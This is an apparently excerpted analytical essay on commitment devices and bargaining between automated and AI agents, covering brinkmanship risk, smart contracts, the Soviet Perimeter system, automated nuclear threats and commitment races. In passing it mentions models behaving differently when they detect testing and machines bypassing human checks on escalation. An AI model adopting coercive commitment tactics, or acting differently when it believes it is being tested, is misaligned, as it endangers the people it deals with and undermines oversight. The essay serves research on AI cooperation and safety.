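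The agents may misjudge r or disagree about it. In the original example, A gains at most 1 unit over giving way, so it has little room for error. If the true risk is 1/3 but B estimates it at 30%, even an ordinary B defies A, and A expects −2. If A adds a safety margin and the true risk turns out to be 60%, A expects 1.4, which is less than it would get by giving way.

Experience is a poor guide to such risks. Schelling pointed out that surviving one round of Russian roulette gives a person little reason to think the game is safe. Suppose A thinks the risk of a crash from overloading is equally likely to be 1/3 or 5%. One overload without a crash should lower the probability that the risk is 1/3 only from 50% to 41%. Repeated use also adds to the danger. At a risk of 1/3, one encounter in six ends in disaster, so an agent that makes the threat in ten separate disputes has an 84% chance of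 causing at least one.

The risk is also higher when both sides make such threats. If A and B each start a process with an independent 20% chance of causing a crash, the combined risk is 36%. That is more than an agent with a resolve of 1/3 would accept even to be sure of winning. An operator who checked only its own program would see a 20% risk and might think it acceptable.

An accident can look like an attack. Suppose A's overloading accidentally deletes some of B's work without crashing the machines. B can't easily tell whether A meant to do this, especially since A has just threatened it. If B retaliates, A faces more risk than it planned for. Schelling described a similar uncertainty about a limited nuclear reprisal. The victim might recognise that the attacker meant to go no further but would probably still respond, and the exchange could then die out or grow. Simulated crises can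 help show how automated agents react to such accidents.

Speed makes all these mistakes harder to correct, although in theory it need not raise the total risk. Powell credits the economist Barry Nalebuff with showing that when danger rises faster, states quit sooner and run the same risk overall. This assumes they can quit in time. If overloading carries a 2% risk of a crash per second instead of per minute, the chance of a crash within one minute is about 70%. Two programs might agree to stop within milliseconds, but B may still need several minutes to move its work or get a person's approval. If the risk begins before B complies, it therefore has to accumulate slowly enough for B to finish the slowest of those steps, however quickly the programs exchange messages.

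## Choosing a commitment device and checking that it binds

A threat to create a small risk of disaster is easier to make credible than a threat of certain disaster, but an agent that can stop the process still needs a commitment device to keep it from backing out.

In the deterrence game, if B has not committed to fighting, it yields when A demands 8 units, because keeping 2 is better than a fight that leaves both at −10. A device that made B fight such a demand would be worth 3 units to B if A knew about it, because A would then keep to the even division and B would get 5 units instead of 2.

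### What a device has to do

A must learn of the device before choosing its demand, and must understand what the device will make B do. B must be unable to undo the device, or must lose more by undoing it than by fighting. The device should start a fight only if A has actually demanded 8, and B must be able to survive a fight that the device starts by mistake.

Suppose the device starts a fight by mistake with probability f when A has made no demand. As with a missed signal, B expects 5 − 15f, so the device helps only if f is below 0.2. If a mistaken fight gave B −1,000 instead of −10, f would have to be below about 0.003. If the risk of a mistaken fight is 1% per day, f reaches about 0.2 after 22 days.

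False triggers also weaken the threat, because they punish A even when it complies. If the device has a 50% chance of starting a fight whatever A does, A expects −2.5 from leaving the division alone and −1 from demanding 8, so it makes the demand.

### Giving up options or handing over the decision

The simplest device is to remove the option of yielding. In the game of chicken, the usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car while the other driver watches. B could similarly delete the code that lets its program transfer units to A. This device doesn't depend on a sensor that could misfire, but it also prevents B from yielding if A has already bound itself to demand 8.

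When the option is a piece of software, the main weakness is that B can undo its deletion. Unlike a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel, B can restore the code from a backup, and A can't confirm that no backup exists.

B could instead give the decision to a delegate with different incentives. A delegate that receives a fee of 1 unit unless it yields, and loses nothing in a fight, will fight where B would not. The commitment works only if A knows about the fee and B cannot dismiss the delegate or change its terms once A has made a demand.

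A could still bribe the delegate. Getting 8 units instead of 5 is worth 3 to A, so it could pay the delegate 2 to yield, and both would gain. B could prevent this by paying a fee above 3, but the fee would cost B more than the 3 units it protects. A delegate with its own reasons to stand firm, such as a reputation with other clients, would be cheaper.

Governments delegate nuclear decisions too. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) discusses the letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Nobody can withdraw the order after the strike, so the commitment binds if the commanders obey. But the letters are secret, so only the possibility that they order retaliation can deter an enemy.

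A human delegate can refuse an order that looks like a mistake, but can also make mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that giving launch authority to lower-level commanders can make a nuclear threat more credible, partly by raising the risk that an officer acts without permission.

### Deposits and smart contracts

A deposit commits B to fighting by making it lose money if it yields. If B places money worth 13 units with a third party and forfeits it by yielding, then yielding gives B −11, which is worse than the −10 it gets from fighting, so B fights.

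A deposit limits the damage from mistakes better than the other devices. If the third party wrongly decides that B has yielded, B loses the money but no fight follows. If B discovers that a fight would leave it at −100, it can still give up the deposit and end at −11.

B's commitment can fail because the third party is able to release B from it. Once A has demanded 8, a fight would leave A and B at −10 each, and the third party would have to return the deposit. All three do better if A pays the third party 1 unit to release B and B then yields. To prevent this, B needs an arrangement that nobody has the authority to cancel.

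A smart contract can provide a commitment device. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Once the contract is running, its creator no longer controls it, and on most blockchains anyone can read it. The contract could destroy B's deposit if B yields, so A would have nobody to bribe.

Smart contracts are less reliable at triggering only on the stated condition. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues point out that a contract may receive inaccurate information. If the contract relies on a report that B has yielded, whoever supplies the report controls the deposit. The operators who put transactions in order can also see a commitment before it takes effect and insert their own ahead of it. An agent might also flood the network so that its rival's commitment arrives too late.

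Sun and colleagues distinguish commitments enforced by cryptography from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. Most working systems use penalties because they are cheaper, but a penalty fails when someone can gain much more by breaking the commitment than the penalty would take from them. They mention incidents in which people exploited this kind of gap and caused a loss of $20 million.

A smart contract can directly control only the assets recorded on its blockchain. It can take B's deposit, but it can't shut down a network link unless someone has connected the link to it.

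### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Because smart contracts are public, one contract can depend on what another contains. Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if its maker can't revoke it and can make it conditional on other players' commitments. In their example, one player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the threat of annihilation isn't credible. If the second player can deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless the first player gives up the coin, the first player gives it up.

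In the deterrence game, the outcome depends on who can deploy a contract and in what order:

| Who can deploy a contract | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8, 2 |
| Only A | 8, 2 |
| Only B | 5, 5 |
| Both, A first | 8, 2 |
| Both, B first | 5, 5 |

If B goes first, it deploys a contract that commits it to fight if A demands 8, so A makes no demand. If A goes first, it deploys a contract that commits it to demanding 8 whatever happens, and a contract to fight would then only hurt B.

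A can also make its contract depend on B's. Suppose A goes first and commits to demand 8 if B deploys a contract to fight, but leaves its demand open otherwise. Deploying that contract would now cause the fight it was meant to prevent, so B stays unprotected and A can decide later how much to demand. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a prime minister who learns that an enemy's submarines have orders to strike if the British letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would cause an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable.

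When two players can see every move, the one who commits first can obtain an outcome if it can also bring about one that its rival likes less. This can force very large concessions. For example, if A's contract could name any division and crash the machines if B refused, A could demand all 10 units, because B prefers 0 to −10.

A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, in any order. The term refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a leader that commits before its follower. The deterrence game is not resilient, because B's contract changes the result from 8–2 to 5–5. A game is resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it without commitments. A player also gains nothing from committing if it commits last and its only move is the first in the game, because choosing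 a contract is then the same as choosing the move.

Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller could deploy a contract that forced the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, which cost the buyer a deposit. The other was resilient to such contracts. Both schemes do the same job, so a designer can't tell from a scheme's purpose whether it is safe.

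Absolute commitments can also benefit other players. In earlier work on blockchain fees, Landis and Schwartzbach found that one user could commit in a way that got its own transaction processed free and forced the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. Everyone gained except the operator who would have collected the fees.

If a game is resilient when several players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can. A designer can efficiently check whether a two-player game is resilient if both players see every move. With more players, this check is hard in general, so a marketplace with many agents might have weaknesses that nobody can find in advance. The analysis treats the cost of running contracts as negligible, which is reasonable only when the stakes are much larger than that cost.

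### Automatic retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known device for automatic retaliation is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

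Accounts of the last step differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button, while the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers who would have to decide together. Former Soviet officials disagreed even about whether the launch was automatic. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that the system would launch all the missiles automatically, but General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* introduces a major source on Soviet nuclear planning, a 1995 study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former officials.

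Perimeter's trigger was narrow, but the system worked poorly as a threat because the Soviet Union kept it secret. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that experts have published articles about it only since the early 1990s. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described the system to him.

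A secret system can't deter an enemy, but it can affect its owner's decisions. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped develop Perimeter, said it also guarded against hasty launches. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real.

### Do automated threats seem more credible?

In three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version humans kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's action. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would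 use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such an attack, and said whether they would support one.

| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
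| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

The first experiment stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left this out, since a real system might include an override, and the effect on support was no longer statistically significant. The members of Parliament read both versions, in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

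Automation made the politicians less willing to cross the line, even though it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates for an automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

The larger limitation is that participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to establish this for itself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this would be extremely difficult. States would be unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and if automation gave them an advantage, they would have a reason to bluff about using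 it. They argue that a rival could become more cautious even if it only partly believed the system existed, but the experiments didn't vary how certain participants were of this.

In the first experiment, automation also raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, even if NATO never crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. That would make sense if Russia then switched the system off. Otherwise, the target would face the same danger after complying, and the fear would give it less reason to comply.

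### Credibility against the chance to correct an error

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. Perimeter's design also required signs of an explosion, so this warning alone would not have met its conditions. The automated system in the survey experiments, by contrast, would launch on an early-warning signal.

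The deterrence game shows when automation is worth losing such a check. Suppose B's sensors have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a demand from A. B can let the device respond automatically or have a person review each alarm. The reviewer stops nine out of ten false alarms but might also refuse to fight after a real demand.

| B's arrangement | A's choice | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| No device | Demands 8 | 2 |
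| Automatic response | Leaves the division alone | 3.5 |
| Reviewer who would fight after half of real demands | Leaves the division alone | 4.85 |
| Reviewer who would fight after a tenth of real demands | Demands 8 | 0.8 |

The automatic response is better for B than having no device, but the firmer reviewer is better still. A is deterred once it believes the chance of a fight is above about one in six, so making the response certain gives B no further benefit and makes it fight after every false alarm. Automation helps B only if the available reviewer is too reluctant to deter A.

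A gain of 12 percentage points, about the size found in the first experiment, would therefore deter A only if it pushed the perceived chance of a fight past that threshold. A rise from 10% to 22% would deter A, but a rise from 2% to 14% or from 40% to 52% would not change A's decision. When a mistake could mean nuclear war, even a gain that crosses the threshold is unlikely to justify giving up the review.

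A human reviewer can still miss an error. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without questioning it, and of systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), a review of AI's effects on relations between nuclear powers, lists similar concerns, including accidents and machines that bypass human barriers to escalation. If B's reviewer approved every alarm, B's response would again be automatic.

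### What a rival can verify about an AI agent

Suppose B's agent is built on a language model and B says it will fight if A demands 8. A would need to check the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its prompt (its written instructions), the software around it, and B's ability to change any of these later.

B can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal any later change to the file. Showing that those weights produced a particular reply is harder. Cryptographic proofs can do this, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that the proofs made a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model far smaller than many current ones, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Even a perfect proof would show only which model replied. A also needs to know how that model would respond to a demand it hasn't yet received.

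Reading an agent's weights doesn't show whether its commitment binds. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, points out that early work often imagined agents with compact designs that others could inspect, whereas current methods produce large and opaque systems. Researchers can explain some of what happens inside a model, but not enough to guarantee its behaviour in a particular negotiation. The essay adds that even a fully readable agent could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection.

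A prompt is easier to read. B could show A an instruction to fight if A demands 8, but A would have to know that the model receives no other instructions, and the model might not follow this one. If the model fights in all of 300 independent trials, A can be fairly confident that it would back down less than 1% of the time under the same conditions, which is far more certainty than A needs to be deterred. But a real dispute may include arguments that the trials left out, and the model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

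Training the model to stand firm makes the commitment harder to reverse than writing it in a prompt, since B can edit a prompt in seconds. But B could keep a copy of the earlier weights and switch back to them, and A can't prove that no such copy exists.

The surrounding software can override the model, for example by blocking an order to fight or passing the decision to a person after ten minutes. It can also strengthen the commitment. If a short program rejects every transfer that would leave B with less than 5 units, the model can't give those units away, whatever it writes. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that a simple automatic mechanism, kept separate from the agent's more complex reasoning, can be unambiguous to outsiders.

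A still has to confirm that B is running the program it showed. Some processors can produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, which helps if A trusts the manufacturer and all of B's transfers pass through that processor. The statement describes the software at one moment, so B could replace the software later. B could prevent this by giving a third party sole control over changes until the dispute ends, but A might then bribe the third party, as it could bribe one holding a deposit.

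The essay also considers a much more capable system that would judge whether other agents' commitments were sincere. Several agents could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. However, the system might take more resources than the agreements it made possible were worth, and even then it might be unable to understand a complex neural network. A chain of trust would take fewer resources. If A trusts C because they share many components, and C trusts B because they have a long history, C could vouch for B. A would then be relying on C's honesty as well as its judgement.

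For a dispute over 10 units, B would probably do best to let the language model negotiate and put the commitment in a short program that A can read. The program should have an expiry date and let someone outside B's control stop a fight that began by mistake. A would have to know about this safeguard, and it would weaken the threat a little, but that is acceptable as long as a fight remains likely enough to deter A.

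## When both agents can bind themselves

A commitment device is most useful to B when A has none. If both agents can get one, both may bind themselves to demands that add up to more than 10 units. The talks then fail, even if neither agent wanted a breakdown and each knew exactly what the other stood to lose.

### Crawford's model of impasse

Schelling described this danger through examples. The economist Vincent Crawford modeled it rigorously in two stages in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). First, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer then privately learns what it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. The loss could be a forfeited deposit or a union leader's standing with the members. If neither backs down, the talks fail.

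An ambitious demand is therefore a gamble. It succeeds if backing down turns out to be hard for the agent that made it and easy for its rival, and it fails if backing down is hard for both. Crawford found that when backing down is likely to be hard, the bargainers can usually find an equilibrium with no risk of failure. When this is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk. Weak commitments create this risk because two of them rarely hold at once, so neither bargainer has much reason to moderate its demand.

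In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) analyzed a simpler version in which an agent that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole pie. Let q be the probability of the larger loss. If q is below one half, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. In one equilibrium, which exists for any q between 0 and 1, each agent demands a share of (1 + q)/2. When q is 0.05, each demands 5.25 of the 10 units and one negotiation in 400 fails. When q is 0.5, each demands 7.5 units and a quarter of negotiations fail.

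The demands stop at (1 + q)/2 because the more A asks for, the less B gets by accepting. Above that level, B would rather hold out and hope that A backs down, even when B could back down without penalty.

### Trying to commit to 8 units

Suppose A and B can each try to bind themselves to a demand for 8 units. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other, and both agents then see which attempts succeeded. If only one succeeds, that agent gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If neither succeeds, they split the units evenly. If both succeed, the talks fail and each gets 0. The expected payoffs are:

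| | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 5, 5 | 5 − 3q, 5 + 3q |
| **A tries** | 5 + 3q, 5 − 3q | 5 − 5q², 5 − 5q² |

If B doesn't try, A gains 3q by trying. If B does try, A still does better by trying if 5q² is less than 3q, which means q is below 0.6. Below that threshold, trying is better whatever the rival does.

At q = 0.5, both agents try to bind themselves. Each expects 3.75 units instead of 5, and a quarter of the talks fail. Neither agent can do better by holding back alone, because it would then expect only 3.5.

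More reliable devices at first make failure more common, raising its chance from 1% when q is 0.1 to 36% when q is 0.6. Above 0.6, an agent does better not to try if it knows its rival will. There are then equilibria in which only one agent tries, and another in which both choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each agent tries with probability 0.6/q, so 36% of talks still fail and each agent has an expected payoff of 3.2.

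If each side loses 10 when both attempts succeed, as in the original game of chicken, the payoff when both try becomes 5 − 15q² and the threshold falls to 0.2. When q is above 0.2, choosing whether to try is also a game of chicken, since each agent wants to be the only one that tries. If they choose at random, each tries with probability 0.2/q and holds firm 20% of the time. The chance of disaster is 4% and each agent expects 4.4, the same as in the random equilibrium without devices.

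At q = 0.5, each agent therefore does better when a double success is more destructive, because both try less often. Each gets 4.4 on average instead of 3.75. But this depends on both agents knowing how reliable the devices are. If both believe q is 0.15 when it is really 0.5, both will try, and each gets only 1.25 on average.

Charging for attempts could also reduce them. With q at 0.5 and a failed negotiation worth 0, an agent gains 0.25 by trying if its rival also tries and 1.5 if its rival doesn't. A fee of 0.3 would make trying unprofitable for an agent whose rival was sure to try, but it would take a fee above 1.5 to stop both. A marketplace that hosts automated agents could set such a fee, though it would first need to know what attempts are worth to the agents.

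### When agents can demand everything

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let the negotiators choose how much to demand and subtracted a small amount, c, from a negotiator's payoff for each attempt to commit. They found that if attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, only one outcome remains once the negotiators rule out choices that are certain to be worse than others. In that outcome, conflict occurs with probability q².

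Their argument has three steps, illustrated here with the 10 units. A gains nothing by binding itself to 5 units or less, since it would get at least as much by staying flexible and would save c. The same is true of B, so the only commitments left are to more than 5 units. Any two of these clash, and the loss from a clash is the same however large the demands are, so an agent that commits at all should demand all 10. Finally, against a rival trying for all 10, an agent expects 5(1 − q) if it stays flexible and 5(1 − q²) − c if it also tries for all 10, so trying is better if c is below 5q(1 − q).

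This condition holds even for very reliable devices if making an attempt reduces an agent's payoff by a small enough amount. At q = 0.9, 81% of talks fail and each agent expects less than 1 unit. The threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example disappears because a flexible agent now gets nothing when its rival succeeds, so it no longer risks losing 2 units by trying to commit. A threshold would return if failed talks left the agents worse off than getting nothing. For example, if each agent lost 10 units when both succeeded, trying for everything against a rival doing the same would be better only when q was below one third.

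If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one agent takes everything. In the third, conflict is very likely. If each attempt costs 0.1 units, each agent would try to commit 98% of the time and 96% of talks would fail.

Miettinen (2022) concludes in a survey of this work, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, that costly commitments with uncertain success can make waste unavoidable. Neither of Fearon's main explanations applies here, since the agents have no private information and the talks fail because they can commit.

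Dutta objected to the assumption in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model that an agent has to back down if its attempt to bind itself fails. A real agent could still hold out, and would want to if it expected its rival to give way. In the example with 8 units, the even split after two failed attempts depends on a similar assumption.

In Dutta's main model, the cost of backing down ranges from zero to more than the whole pie, and the agents learn both costs almost exactly after making incompatible demands. If both face the same cost, disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium. An agent that demands much more than its rival makes the rival less willing to concede, so the greedier agent gives way unless the cost is high enough to keep both from backing down. Disagreement also disappears when the two costs are independent, provided that high costs are likely enough. But if the cost can only be zero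 or prohibitive, it is again an equilibrium for both agents to demand everything.

This difference could affect which device to choose. A rule in unalterable code either binds or doesn't, which resembles the case with only two possible costs. A deposit whose loss grows with the size of the concession is closer to the case with many possible costs. Dutta's results suggest that such deposits might cause fewer failures, but he did not model automated agents.

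Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), also derives commitment from the cost of conceding, and the players' demands determine how strong that commitment is. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, while others may face delay.

### Devices that rarely work

Most real commitments are weak. In May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in its debt negotiations. In July he accepted terms that crossed almost all of his red lines. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a negotiator would announce positions that few people expect to last.

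In Tatur's basic model, each side proposes terms and can try to commit to them. An attempt works only with a small probability, and the rival sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If both agents are free to compromise, they meet in the middle, so a higher opening demand improves an agent's final terms. As the probability of success approaches zero, both sides still try to commit, but their proposals move closer together and they almost always compromise. The result approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

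Tatur's example of the general pattern is a 2015 German wage dispute. The union IG Metall demanded a rise of 5.5%, the employers offered 2.2%, and the two sides settled on 3.4%.

Even unreliable devices affect the terms if one is more reliable than the other. B's only reason not to insist on its own proposal is that A might really be unable to back down, so a more reliable device lets A ask for more. If A's device is three times as likely to work as B's, and both are very unlikely to work, A gets about 7.5 of the 10 units. In models like Abreu and Gul's, where agents can imitate obstinate types and wait, the same threefold advantage would stop mattering as both probabilities shrank.

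Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that end at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and agree when one commitment ends, so the conflict delays agreement instead of preventing it. The terms are more equal when commitments end sooner. This is another reason to give an automated commitment an expiry date, although delay can also be harmful.

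More parties can make impasse harder to avoid. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a chosen minimum, and the declaration binds with some probability. If every player has to agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a player that demands too much.

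### Commitment between people

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested binding commitments with pairs of people dividing 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Some groups played without commitments. In others, the responder could first commit to a minimum, or both could commit at the same time.

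A purely self-interested responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, because the proposer would still get 2. Responders instead committed to about half the money. When both sides could commit, responders stayed even closer to half, and proposers made similar commitments although they had no theoretical reason to. In the late rounds, almost every pair that could commit reached agreement, while pairs that couldn't still lost money through rejections.

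These results count against the prediction that people will rush to make extreme demands. They don't test Ellingsen and Miettinen's central case, because every commitment in the experiment was certain to bind. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the pattern best. A program would behave the same way only if it had learned those concerns or its operator had written them in. Those concerns would also give less guidance in a dispute where equality could mean several things.

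### The race to commit first

An agent with no reason to limit its demand to half may try to bind itself before it learns what its rival has done. If both agents do this, they are in a commitment race. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, set out the problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*.

Kokotajlo considered agents that choose only by the expected consequences of each action and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten a rival that is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. He called such agents both bullies and cowards. Whichever commits first can largely control the others, so each wants to commit early, even though all would benefit from learning more beforehand.

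In this argument, an agent comes second if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, even if it acts earlier in time. If A can predict B's commitment by studying B's code, A may give way to it before B has done anything, so thinking longer about a rival can weaken an agent's position.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, their commitments lead them into war.

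This could happen when the agents divide the 10 units. Suppose A can use all 10 but B can use only 6. The Nash solution still gives each agent 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 and B 3.75, which is 62.5% of the most that each could use. If A has bound itself to fight for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B for its Nash share, their demands add up to 11.25 units, and each sees the other as the aggressor.

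One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to be early could make them commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. He answered that a program can bind itself by changing its code, that its commitments may be easier to believe, and that some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He also said he was not certain the problem was large.

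A more direct reply is to give rivals no reason to race. Suppose B will refuse a demand for 8 so often that A would expect less than 5 from making it. A then gains nothing by committing first, but this deters A only if A knows it before committing. B also needs a standard for deciding which demands to refuse, and Kokotajlo's two systems came into conflict over that standard.

B could also avoid finding out what A has done. In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel is useless against a blindfolded driver. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) relied on the similar idea that an agent can resist influence by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into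 disaster.

### Two demands for 60%

Suppose A and B each lock in a demand for 6 of the 10 units before seeing the other's demand. The demands total 12 units, so the talks fail and each agent gets 0.

Each demand could have been reasonable given what the agent believed. Let s be the probability A assigns to B having locked in a demand for 6. If A locks in the same demand, it expects 6(1 − s). If it stays flexible, it gets 4 against a locked-in B and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − s. Locking in is therefore better when s is below 0.2. If each agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has locked in, both lock in.

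This pair of choices is not a Nash equilibrium, because each agent would rather have accepted 4 once it learned what the other had done. A theory that considers only equilibria would not predict it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) therefore doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs or reach an equilibrium.

His model has two phases, separated by the time T at which each agent knows the single program the other has committed to. Before T, the agents can restrict how they will bargain. After T, the programs credibly report their demands and what each will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The talks end when the demands are compatible or the programs lock in incompatible ones.

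Before T, an agent can make a commitment, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. News of a commitment may take time to arrive, and if the 60% demands were already final by then, T would come too late to help.

A commitment made before T can be partial. An agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put a strong norm of symmetry in a document that others can audit. For example, if A and B each ruled out only accepting less than 4 units, any split that gives A between 4 and 6 would still be possible. Each agent would be protected against an extreme demand and could wait to choose its final terms until it knew more about the other.

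DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might close its channel. Suppose A wants to adopt a careful program that accepts no less than 5, but can't yet prove that it will. If A can see B's commitments in the meantime, B has a reason to lock in a demand for 6, since A might respond by accepting 4. If B knows that A can't see the demand before adopting its program, B expects a demand for 6 to lead to failure and does better by demanding 5. But B may close its own channel for the same reason. If each then adopts a program that requires 6, neither learns of the clash until it is too late to change.

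The model is heavily simplified. Every commitment is fully credible, the agents have no private information about their types, only two agents interact, and their human developers' choices are left out. DiGiovanni doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change which measures against conflict are most promising. He published the model as a framework and left its main implications for later work, so it doesn't yet predict how often races would end in conflict.

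A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* questioned whether overlapping demands have to destroy everything. In the reader's proposal, each agent first cuts the other's share to what its own demand would leave. It then destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both agents demand d of the 10 units, each ends with 20 − 3d. Each gets 4.7 if both demand 5.1, and 2 if both demand 6. If both demand 6⅔ or more, neither gets anything.

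The extra destruction discourages excessive demands. Suppose B demands 5 and each agent only cuts the other back, with no extra destruction. A would end with 5 whether it demanded 5 or 7. If B had demanded only 3, A would have got 7 by demanding it, so A loses nothing by asking for too much. The proposal works only if both agents adopt it before they clash.

### Programs that read each other

A could commit to terms that depend on B's commitment instead of locking in 60%. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such conditional commitments in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own.

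Tennenholtz applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. When q is 0.5, choosing whether to try to commit to 8 units is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 5 if neither tries, but each would gain by trying, so both try and expect 3.75.

Suppose both agents submit this program:

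*If the other program is identical to this one, don't try to commit. Otherwise, try to commit to 8.*

The programs match, so neither agent tries to commit and each gets 5. If A submits any other program, B's program tries to commit, and A can expect at most 3.75. Neither agent gains by changing its program, so the even split is now an equilibrium.

As with any commitment in code, each agent needs proof that the other will run the program it showed, which smart contracts can provide in some simple cases. Requiring an exact match makes cooperation fragile, because even an extra space or a different programming language would trigger the attempt to commit. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust method, in which a program runs the other program and responds to what it does. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running the other one, which keeps the two from simulating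 each other forever.

### Why lopsided outcomes are also possible

Program equilibrium allows many outcomes besides the even split. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments, which is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The range includes any outcome the players can jointly bring about that gives each at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to punish it.

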